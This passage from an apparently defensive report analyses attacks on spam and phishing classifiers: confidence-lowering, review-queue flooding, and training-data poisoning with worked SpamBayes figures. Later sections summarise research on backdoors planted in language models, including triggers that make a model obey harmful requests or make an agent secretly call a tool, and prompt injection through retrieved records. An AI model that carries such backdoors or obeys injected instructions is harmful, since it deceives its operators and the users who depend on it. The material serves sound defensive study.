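L = Σ p_k log( C · p_k )

where C is the number of classes. L is zero only when every class has the same probability. They also gave lower priority to edges likely to change the label, added a step that restores the label if it does change, and kept several partly altered graphs in play instead of following only the best one.

In a test on 100 nodes, the new method succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.364. A standard graph attack using the older objective succeeded 76 times and lowered it by 0.285. Adding and removing edges at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, so an attacker with no knowledge of the model could achieve about two thirds of the new method's reduction.

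For a spam filter with two classes, both objectives are lowest when the probability is 0.5, so the new objective doesn't change the target. The findings about edges are more relevant, because words in an email, like edges, are either present or absent, and each one can change the score a lot.

Dang and colleagues prove that an ideal underconfidence attack produces a calibration error equal to the model's accuracy minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes. For a two-class filter that is right 98% of the time, the error is 0.48. They conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable. More accurate models do have a larger calibration error under this attack, but mostly because calibration error measures the gap between accuracy and confidence, and the ideal attack always lowers confidence to 1/C. The result does not show that an accurate filter is easier to attack.

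The most effective defence on Cora, a standard graph of research papers, was DCGC, a calibration method that gives more weight to informative edges. Its error under the full attack was 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the other eight methods.

### Evidence from text

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied text rather than images. They asked language models to answer questions and state their confidence as a percentage. They then attacked the models by rewording the questions to lower that percentage while roughly keeping the meaning.

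One attack tried random synonyms, swapped neighbouring words and deleted others. Across GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, it lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points where it worked. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been correct, so it partly counts as evasion. The attack affected GPT-4o less, lowering its confidence on 38% of questions, by 11 points, and changing 13% of its correct answers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried didn't help or made matters worse.

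They also checked sentences that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether a review was positive or negative. Those changes reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. This suggests that evasion doesn't automatically lower confidence, and an attacker may have to try to lower it deliberately.

This research is limited mainly because most of the experiments use images, and their results are a poor guide to attacks on mail filters. The attackers in those experiments saw exact probabilities and could change each pixel only slightly, whereas an outsider who sends mail sees no scores and can add any number of words. In the closest mail experiment, Wittel and Wu used good words to move nearly every version of one short spam message into SpamBayes's unsure band, without any feedback from the filter. A company would have to repeat the test on its own spam to learn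 how often the attack works.

### Attacks on deferral to people

When a system passes uncertain cases to people, an attacker can choose who handles a case or how many cases arrive. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a router sends each input to a model or to one of several experts. The attacker alters the input so that the router picks the wrong one. The researchers suggest a financial motive, since an attacker could steer work to a partner among the experts if they are paid per case.

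Montreuil and colleagues simulated three experts on CIFAR-100. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right on certain categories, and the third covered only a few categories. Without an attack, the whole system was right 72.8% of the time. An attack that sent images to any unsuitable destination reduced this to 17.2%, and one that sent them to the weak expert reduced it to 13.4%. A router they trained to resist such attacks kept accuracy at 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second. Without an attack, its accuracy was 67.0%, about six percentage points lower than the original system's.

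Montreuil and colleagues also mention overloading the experts, but these results concern misrouting. Their simulated experts have no queue and never get tired. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, supply the missing part, although they do not study attacks. In their model, a system either uses a language model's answer or sends the question to experts who can handle only so many at a time. Each deferral delays the ones behind it. The best policy is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below

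τ(b) = 1 − M(b) / c

where b is the number of cases already waiting, M(b) is the full cost of adding another, including the delay to later cases, and c is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50. If adding a case to an empty queue costs $2, the system should defer whenever the model is less than 96% likely to be right. If a long queue raises that cost to $20, it should defer only below 60%.

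Once the queue is full, the system has to use the model's answer, however low its confidence. An attacker could therefore fill the queue with junk and then send the message that matters. Saketos and colleagues assume that cases arrive according to a fixed distribution, but an attacker would deliberately break that assumption.

### A review queue under attack

Suppose a company's filter marks 5,000 messages a day as unsure, of which 2,000 are legitimate and 3,000 are spam. Staff can review 6,000 messages a day, in order of arrival. One day an attacker sends 10,000 more spam messages, spread evenly through the day, and the filter marks them all as unsure.

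They get through 6,000 of the 15,000 and leave 9,000. Of those, 6,000 are the attacker's, 1,800 are other spam and 1,200 are legitimate. The company can do one of three things with them:

| Choice | Result | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 7,800 spam messages reach inboxes, and the 1,200 legitimate ones arrive the same day | The attacker, if the aim was to deliver the spam, and other spammers who had nothing to do with the attack |
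| Block | No spam gets through, but the company loses 1,200 legitimate messages | Someone who wants the company to miss mail, such as a rival bidder |
| Hold | Nothing is lost, but some of the 1,200 wait about a day and a half | Someone who gains from a delay, such as a rival bidder on the day before a deadline |

If the company always makes the same choice, an attacker who knows the choice can plan around it. Reviewing mail from known correspondents first would protect many of the legitimate messages under any of the three policies, as long as the company checks that the sender's address is genuine. Grouping similar messages would also help. If the 10,000 messages are variations on 50 texts, staff might need to make only 50 decisions. An attacker can make grouping harder by using a language model to reword every message.

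Holding mail has a longer effect than the table shows. The company can review only 1,000 extra messages a day, so a backlog of 9,000 takes another nine days to clear. Adding up the backlog at the end of each day gives 45,000 message-days of waiting. Doubling the attack from 10,000 messages to 20,000 would more than quadruple the total, to 190,000, because the larger backlog also takes longer to clear. An attacker who can continue indefinitely could make the queue grow without limit by sending just over 1,000 messages a day.

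Even these figures assume that staff work at full speed during the attack. *RADAMS* (2021) models security staff who face a flood of decoy alerts. The staff may never open an alert, may abandon it for a newer one, or may check it fully and still not know whether it is real. If interruptions slowed the company's reviewers by a fifth, they could handle only 4,800 messages a day. The normal load is 5,000, so the backlog would keep growing after the attack stopped.

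### False alarms and throttling

An attacker can also use up the hours staff spend checking alerts by causing a flood of false alarms, making the classifier confident that thousands of harmless inputs are dangerous. Marshall and colleagues treat this as a form of confidence reduction, but a threat model should list it separately because a company that monitors only the inputs its classifier is unsure about would miss it.

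The method is old. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes attackers who send network traffic that imitates known attacks. Two tools, Stick and Snot, read the patterns from the public rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, and generated matching traffic. The detector might then lose alerts or stop working, and analysts might be unable to pick out a real attack. Because Snort's rules were public, the attackers could know exactly what would trigger an alert, which a spammer cannot know when a company's word counts are private.

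MITRE's ATLAS entry on junk data now includes AI agents. An attacker can trigger large numbers of minor agent actions that need human approval, so that reviewers spend their time on trivial requests. The damage can also continue after the attack ends. Another ATLAS entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, covers attacks that wear down an organisation's trust in a system until its staff go back to doing the work by hand.

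Marshall and colleagues recommend throttling, which limits how many alerts a single source can generate. Suppose the company in the example sends its reviewers at most 20 unsure messages from each sender per day. If all 10,000 attack messages come from one address, only 20 reach the reviewers and the queue stays within its capacity. If the attacker instead sends 20 messages from each of 500 addresses, the limit has no effect. An attacker could also forge a customer's address and use up that customer's allowance, unless the company verifies senders before it counts their messages.

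A throttle can also hide an important alert. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes an algorithm meant to reduce the number of alerts during a flood while minimizing the chance of missing an important one. The paper also describes an existing technique that compares alerts with the steps of known attacks and shows only those that fit a threatening sequence. This technique suits network break-ins, which often take several steps, better than phishing, where a single email may be the whole attack. For mail, the company still has to decide whether to release, block or hold the messages above the limit.

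## Experiments on noise and poisoned training data

Messages that a spammer sends to fool a filter or flood its reviewers can later become training examples for that filter. Poisoning experiments measure how such examples affect the model. The harm depends partly on how the examples enter the training data, because each route lets an attacker control a different part of the example.

### Routes into the training data

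When a company retrains on the mail it receives, anyone who can send it mail can add text to the training data, but the company still chooses the label. Nelson and colleagues tested SpamBayes against an attacker who could write any message body but not the header, and the company always labeled the attack messages as spam. They note that attack messages labeled as legitimate could be more powerful, because they could get spam into the inbox.

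An attacker who poisons training data through user reports chooses the label but usually not the text. An attacker who sends a message from outside the mail service and then reports it from an account on that service controls both. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that an attacker may need only to create a user account to get into the training data.

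Developers also collect training examples from sources that outsiders can change. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov) mentions honeypots, decoy systems that often collect malware for training. Decoy email addresses collect spam in a similar way, and if everything sent to such an address is labeled "spam", an attacker who discovers it can add any text to the spam examples. Developers of large language models take much of their training text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

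A company that buys labeled data, or pays contractors to produce it, depends on the supplier for both text and labels. Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but note that researchers have studied this route less. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) suggest in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* that an attacker can also publish a poisoned data set and wait for others to use it.

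### Random errors and chosen errors

The mildest kind of contamination is a wrong label on a genuine example. The error need not be random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes malicious label noise, in which an adversary can change only a randomly selected set of labels. The adversary decides whether to flip each of these labels but doesn't write any text.

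Classifiers can tolerate a lot of random noise. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that logistic regression lost seven percentage points of accuracy on the MNIST digits when 20% of the training labels were flipped. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point at every noise level tested.

Label noise does more harm when it falls on certain examples than when it is random. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), classifiers withstand randomly flipped labels up to a tipping point and then fail badly. When the flips fall on the examples whose correct label is clearest, accuracy is significantly lower even at small amounts of noise. A company shouldn't assume that its own labeling mistakes are random, because staff errors may be concentrated in particular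 kinds of mail, such as newsletters.

An attacker who can also write the text has a much larger advantage. Suppose a word appears in 100 of a company's 5,000 legitimate training messages and in none of its 5,000 spam messages, so SpamBayes gives it a raw spam score of 0. If staff mislabel a random 1% of all the messages, on average one of those 100 ends up among the spam, and the score rises to 0.01. For such a word the score equals the error rate, so random errors would have to affect 50% of the messages to raise it to 0.5. An attacker can raise it to 0.5 by sending 101 spam messages that contain the word, or about 1% of the training data.

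Biggio and colleagues show how an attacker can craft a poisoned training example for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that leaves as wide a gap as it can between two classes. The attacker copies a training example and reverses its label. A search then changes the example's features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's errors on a separate set of data, and updates the model after every step. The search stops when the errors no longer rise noticeably. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, but they suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead.

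Attacking SpamBayes doesn't require such a search. Nelson and colleagues observe that adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and that a message's spam score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. The best attack message therefore includes as many as possible of the words that will appear in the victim's legitimate mail.

### A dictionary in the training data

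An attacker who knows only the language of a company's mail can send it emails containing the words of a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on real mail from the energy company Enron, with spam added. They trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and then added attack emails labeled as spam.

The experiments compared three word lists. The first simulated an ideal list containing every word that could occur in the mail, and it quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. The second was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The third held the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage than the longer dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

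With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The published figure doesn't separate messages marked as spam from those marked unsure. Nelson and colleagues conclude that most users would have no reason to keep such a filter.

SpamBayes's formula shows which words the attack changes most. This table assumes that a word appears in no spam before the attack and in all 101 attack emails:

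| Legitimate messages containing the word, out of 5,000 | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

SpamBayes's correction for rare words changes the scores in the last column by less than 0.01. Because the company has almost as many spam messages as legitimate ones, the score is close to k / (k + h), where k is the number of attack emails and h is the number of legitimate messages that contain the word.

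The attack removes some evidence that a message is legitimate and reverses other evidence. SpamBayes ignores a word that now scores 0.50 because the score is too close to the middle, so the word no longer counts in a message's favor. Suppose a legitimate message has ten words from the first row and ten from the third. All 20 words counted as evidence of legitimacy before the attack, but afterward the message scores about 0.49 and SpamBayes labels it unsure. A message with five words from the first row and 15 from the third scores 0.97 and goes to the spam folder.

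The 1% figure understates how much the attacker has to send. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. At that rate, the 101 emails supplied about three quarters of all the tokens.

A company could make this attack harder by training on only the first 1,000 words of each message. To include each of the 90,000 words 101 times, the attacker would have to send 9,090 emails, almost as many as the whole training set. Those emails would also increase the total number of spam messages, so a word found in ten legitimate messages would get a spam score of 0.78 instead of 0.91. The attacker could send fewer emails by including only words common in business mail, but the attack would still not be small.

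### Blocking one expected message

A length limit does not protect against a focused attack, which needs only the words of one target message. Nelson and colleagues point out that if the target is a rival's bid, it may follow a common template, so an attacker could easily guess much of its wording.

The test used a SpamBayes filter trained on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, with 20 legitimate emails chosen at random as targets. Each attack email had a header from real spam and a body containing words from the target. The attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a set probability, from 10% to 90%.

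With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed the label of 60% of the targets to spam or unsure. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues also describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of the set's 5,000 emails.

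In another test, the attacker guessed half the words but sent only 100 emails, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The number of emails probably matters so much because words that are common in legitimate mail need more attack emails to change their scores enough. After 100 attack emails, a word found in five of the 2,500 legitimate messages scores about 0.95, but a word found in 250 of them scores only 0.28, which still counts as evidence that the target is legitimate. Raising that word's score to 0.52, where SpamBayes ignores it, takes about 300 attack emails.

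Words that the attacker fails to guess give the target little extra protection. Their scores fall slightly because the attack emails increase the spam total without containing those words, but the scores of the guessed words rise much more.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, it trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares how well the two classify other mail. If the message makes the filter much worse, the defence leaves it out of the training data.

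Each small filter in the test learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others. The results for each new message were averaged over five runs with different samples. Adding a word-list email to the training data reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every word-list email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

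The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow, and the experiment was small. An attacker might also stay below the cut-off by spreading the word list over many shorter emails, since each email would do less damage.

The defence did not detect focused attacks, because they harm a future message that is not in the sample. Adding verified customer messages to the sample might catch an attack on one of those customers, but not an attack on a new customer whose mail the company has never seen.

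Nelson and colleagues' other defence adjusts the two thresholds. A word-list attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the messages may stay in the same order even if their scores change. They trained a filter on half the data, scored the other half, and counted the mistakes that would result from each possible cut-off. They set the lower threshold where missed spam made up 5% of the mistakes, and the upper one where it made up 95%.

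After this change, the filter never labeled legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set. A company that reviews unsure mail by hand would keep its customers' messages, but its reviewers would also have to check nearly all the spam, which would suit an attacker who wanted to overload them.

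### Removing unusual examples

Many companies have too much data to test every example separately. Data sanitisation takes less computation. It removes training examples that look unusual and trains the model on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five automatic methods on linear SVMs. Two of them measure how far an example lies from the average of its class, either in every direction or only along the line between the two class averages. The other three remove examples that a first model fits badly, that don't follow the main patterns in the data, or that have no close neighbours.

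Each method removed the most unusual 5% of each class. All the older poisoning attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against these defences, but their own attacks succeeded. The table gives the error rates when the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean training set:

| Data | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
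| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

For the Enron data, 3% is about 124 messages. With 1% poison, or about 41 messages, the error still rose to 13%.

One of the attacks' two methods for avoiding removal is to place poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbors and the group looks like a normal pattern. Koh and colleagues prove that, against a two-class SVM or logistic regression, copies of just two examples, one from each class, can have the same effect as a more varied set, provided the sanitisation rule stays fixed and meets certain conditions. If the company deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can make each copy slightly different.

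The other method searches only among examples within the permitted distance from the class averages. The fastest version first chooses a bad model that still fits most of the clean data, then calculates which poisoned examples would lead the company to learn a model close to it. On the Enron data, this version reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack that improved its examples step by step took 286 minutes.

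Sanitisation can still help despite these results. Without any limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily, and distance checks are enough to protect the digits. Koh and colleagues mention earlier speculation that the number of features and the separation between classes affect how vulnerable the data are. The Enron set has more word features than training messages.

Koh and colleagues also assume a strong attacker, who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker can add examples with both labels, which someone who only sends spam usually can't. The poisoned messages are lists of word counts that might not form sentences, so a person could notice some that an automatic check misses.

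Mohus and colleagues describe a poisoning attack that changes how often two features occur together but not how often each one occurs, so it would pass a check that only counts each feature separately. They tested it on image generators, but the same method also applies to a word and a label. Suppose an attacker with access to a company's labels takes a legitimate message that mentions a product and a spam message that doesn't, and swaps their labels. The total numbers of spam messages and messages that mention the product stay the same, but the product's spam score rises. A daily check of the training data should therefore count words separately for spam and legitimate mail.

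### Detectors that learn from live traffic

Recent experiments on network security show that a small amount of poison can compromise some systems, and that a defence can have serious drawbacks. *WAPP* (2026) studies a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests before they reach a website. This one learns what normal input looks like in each form field and blocks everything else, rather than looking for known attacks. It is trained on requests that an existing firewall has let through.

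The main test used 990 harmless training records and ten attack inputs for a login page's username field. With clean training data, the learned rule blocked all ten. When 0.2% of the training records (about two) were malicious, 17% of the attack inputs passed on average. At 0.5% half of them passed, and at 1% all of them did. Legitimate requests still went through, so ordinary users would have had no reason to complain. In a comment field, 30% of the attack inputs passed even with clean training data, because real comments contain the same punctuation as attacks.

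The researchers then added a defence that checks the source and timing of the training data. It also allows a special character only if that character appears in at least 90% of the values seen for the field. With up to 10% poison in the training data, the defended rules blocked every attack input, but they also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test.

The defence looks much better in a separate test on another data set, where the full set of checks raised a measure of resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90% while blocking only 2.2% of legitimate requests. But that test contained no free text with much punctuation, and the 90% figure does not count blocked legitimate requests. A mail filter defence that blocks most customers' mail would cause the harm the attacker intended, so a company should measure both missed attacks and blocked legitimate mail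 before it adopts one.

How long poison lasts depends on which training data the system keeps. Some detectors store old examples and mix them into every update so that the model does not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that corrupting this store once can affect every later update. SpamBayes has a similar problem if the company never discards training messages. In the word-list example, with 101 attack emails in the training set, a word found in ten of 5,000 legitimate messages scored 0.91. If the company kept the attack emails and only added clean mail, its training set would have to grow to about 40 times its original size before the score fell to 0.2.

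Some newer systems look up labeled examples whenever they classify something, so poisoned examples can affect them without retraining. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that classifies network traffic by retrieving the five most similar records from a collection of 2,000. The attacker added records of real attacks labeled as harmless.

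One or two poisoned records did not change the F1 score, but poisoned records equal to 30% of the collection reduced it from 0.27 to 0.17. Retrieving several records seems to help, because the clean ones outweigh a bad one. In a related test, the attacker put an instruction to the model inside one retrieved record. This changed the label 0.6% to 2.4% of the time when the model received five records, and 35% to 55% of the time when it received only that one.

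The test provides limited evidence about small attacks. The F1 score was an average over ten classes of traffic, so it could hide an attack on one target. The detector was also weak before any poisoning. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.68 on the same traffic without poison.

Apurba and colleagues also tested a defence that moves a record down the list if it resembles a class other than its labelled one. They report that the defended system kept 57% of its original score at 30% poison, while the undefended system kept 62%. From 5% poison upwards, the defended score was never higher than the undefended one, probably because the defence also pushed useful clean records out of the top five. Tests of a defence need to compare it with an undefended system under the same attack, as well as with results on clean data.

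### Share or number of examples

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a share of the training data, as in Kearns and Li's bound, but the guarantee from partition voting is a number of examples. The difference matters to a company whose training set keeps growing, because more data makes an attack harder only if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples.

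Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Researchers trained 72 models, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

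The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a trained model to a task. This time the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed is not always 250. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor in a small language model began to work with about 15 poisoned examples, or 2.7% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs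 stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% whether the backdoor was absent or fully working, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed it.

Complicated behavior can need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers tried to plant a backdoor for an agent in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end of training, even though the model had 32 attempts at each. With 500,000 documents, it worked on 20%. The researchers trained only one model at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain.

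Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

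*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) suggests why poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough. In its simplified model, a network that learns its own features develops a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the attacker needs a trigger only ten times as strong, compared with 100 times as strong without feature learning.

SpamBayes doesn't learn features in this sense, but its formula shows how the effect of poisoned emails on a mail filter depends on the size of the training set. A word's score depends mainly on the ratio of attack emails to legitimate messages that contain it. For an everyday word, the number of legitimate messages containing it grows with the training set. If a company had ten times as much mail, 101 word-list emails would raise the score of a word found in 0.2% of legitimate messages to 0.50 instead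 of 0.91. To reach 0.91, the attacker would have to send about 1,010 emails, the same share of the mail as before.

A new customer's name may appear in only one legitimate message, however large the training set is. Even if the company had ten times as much mail, ten attack emails would still raise the name's score to 0.87, as in the earlier product-name example. Limiting any outsider to 1% of the training data therefore gives a company some protection against a word-list attack, but almost none against an attack on that customer's mail.

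## Attacks seen on deployed systems

Experiments show what an attacker could do to a classifier, but evidence of what attackers actually do comes from deployed systems. This evidence takes several forms, which support different conclusions. Measurements of real traffic show how common a technique is in the monitored mail or web pages. An incident report establishes that somebody tried an attack at least once. A researcher's demonstration on a live product proves that the product had a weakness, but not that any criminal has used it.

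### Invisible characters in phishing mail

In February 2026, a phishing campaign began sending more than a million emails a day that contained invisible characters from Unicode's "Tags" block, a set of 128 codes that most programs don't display. Microsoft (2026) found the campaign while searching for emails that used these characters to hide instructions to AI assistants. The emails it sampled offered business loans and contained no hidden instructions, but the sender had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding".

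A person can still read "funding" after a spammer alters it, but a filter that searches for that exact word no longer finds it. Filters that learn from word counts can miss it too. If SpamBayes treated the altered word as one new token, the token would start at 0.5 and the filter would ignore it. For example, SpamBayes gives a message with four tokens that score 0.95 and four that score 0.05 an overall score of 0.50 and marks it unsure. If the four spam words were altered in this way, only the legitimate ones would count, and the message score would fall to 0.001. This attack removes evidence of spam, unlike a good-word attack, which adds evidence that the message is legitimate.

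Retraining helps only until the spammer changes the pattern. Once ten spam messages in the training data contain the same altered word, SpamBayes gives that word a spam score of about 0.95. But a spammer can make 63 new tokens from "funding" by putting an invisible character into one or more of the six gaps between its letters. Microsoft recommends removing these characters before the filter looks for words, which turns all 63 versions back into "funding". This is a simple case of the feature squeezing that Marshall and colleagues suggested in 2019.

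Microsoft counted the messages that matched a search rule. The first version flagged any character from the block, so it also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as messages from mail-security gateways.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The count had also been low on the weekdays before, so the weekend does not explain the jump, although the campaign later almost stopped at weekends. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million that month, fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after May 15. About 96% of the matches fitted this campaign, which used hundreds of disposable domains and sent its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service.

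Microsoft doesn't say how many of these emails reached an inbox. It reports that protections unrelated to the invisible characters, such as checks on senders and links, flagged more than 99% of the messages, which leaves fewer than 13,000 unflagged on a day with 1.3 million. It also published no comparison with similar emails that lacked the characters, so the data can't show whether the trick helped.

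There is some reason to doubt that the trick worked. The sender ran the campaign for months before adopting it and continued the campaign after dropping it. These characters are so rare in ordinary mail that they can make a spam message easier to recognise, and ActiveCampaign says that its own checks treat heavy use of them as suspicious. The case proves that spammers disguise words on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often the disguise succeeds.

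### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

Many research attacks use a model's gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do the same. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no gradient-based attacks. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector's output was low-confidence for roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

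*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares a website's appearance with the sites of well-known brands. The detector treats the site as phishing if it is highly confident that the site imitates a brand, and as harmless if its confidence is low. Sites with confidence in between go into a queue for security staff, and the detector doesn't block them in the meantime because the company wants to avoid false alarms.

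A phisher can therefore gain just by lowering the classifier's confidence, at least until someone checks the page. This is the closest evidence from deployed systems to the calibration attacks in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that phishers aimed for the unsure band. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the training data.

They examined a small number of the others by hand and found tricks that have been known for decades. Yuan and colleagues reused 100 of the company's pages and report that 25 showed a company's name in a different style and 11 had a stretched logo. Other pages had a blurred logo or an odd background pattern. Two researchers inferred these tactics from the pages' appearance, and only the phishers could confirm them. The 100 pages are not a random sample, so the proportions don't apply to all the phishing that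 the detector missed.

A detector's uncertainty about a page isn't a measure of how dangerous the page is. Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from the detector's queue were so badly made that the researchers expected people to become suspicious. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing. A company with a long review queue could review the convincing pages first.

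Apruzzese and colleagues' other two cases concern the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, so an attacker who evades one model still has to get past the rest of the system. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many test messages. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action triggered a block.

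The other case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it took nearly twice as many queries.

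Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, but acknowledge that they can't rule out that some compute gradients. A carefully optimised page might look ordinary to a person who inspects it.

### Later evidence from phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors from published research on far more pages: 451,514 real phishing pages collected from July 2021 to July 2023. One detector, Phishpedia, caught 88% of the pages that imitated brands on its list, but the results imply that it caught only 31% of the pages that imitated other brands. This agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that detectors miss many pages because the pages are unfamiliar, which requires no skill from the phisher.

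The researchers also reviewed 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. Four of the six look for logos, but one of those flagged 94% of legitimate pages and would be useless in practice. These are the results for the other three:

| Detector | Outdated logo | Other visible difference | Logo looked like the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 15.4% | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 19.4% | 54.2% | 26.4% |
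| Involution | 10.2% | 65.8% | 24.0% |

The visible differences included missing logos, changed colors and added text. Ji and colleagues count outdated logos as an evasion strategy, but a phisher may have copied an old version of the site. Some of the other differences could also be accidental, so the table gives an upper limit on deliberate visible tricks.

The pages with realistic logos are the best candidates for a more sophisticated attack. Ji and colleagues examined logos that the detector found but gave too low a similarity score. Phishpedia requires a score of 0.83, and 190 of the 206 logos it missed this way scored between 0.60 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be learning to stay below the threshold while keeping the logo convincing. However, any logo missed this way has to score below the threshold, and 0.60 to 0.83 is a wide range, so ordinary copying might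 produce similar scores. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare these logos with copies that nobody had tried to disguise.

### Mail that passed every filter at five companies

Evidence from corporate mail is more relevant to a company filter. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies five companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial security products remove 17% of these emails. Staff report about 14,000 of the delivered emails as suspicious, and experts confirm that about 500 of those are malicious, which is at least one for every 100,000 delivered. Most of the other reported emails are spam, and 35% are legitimate.

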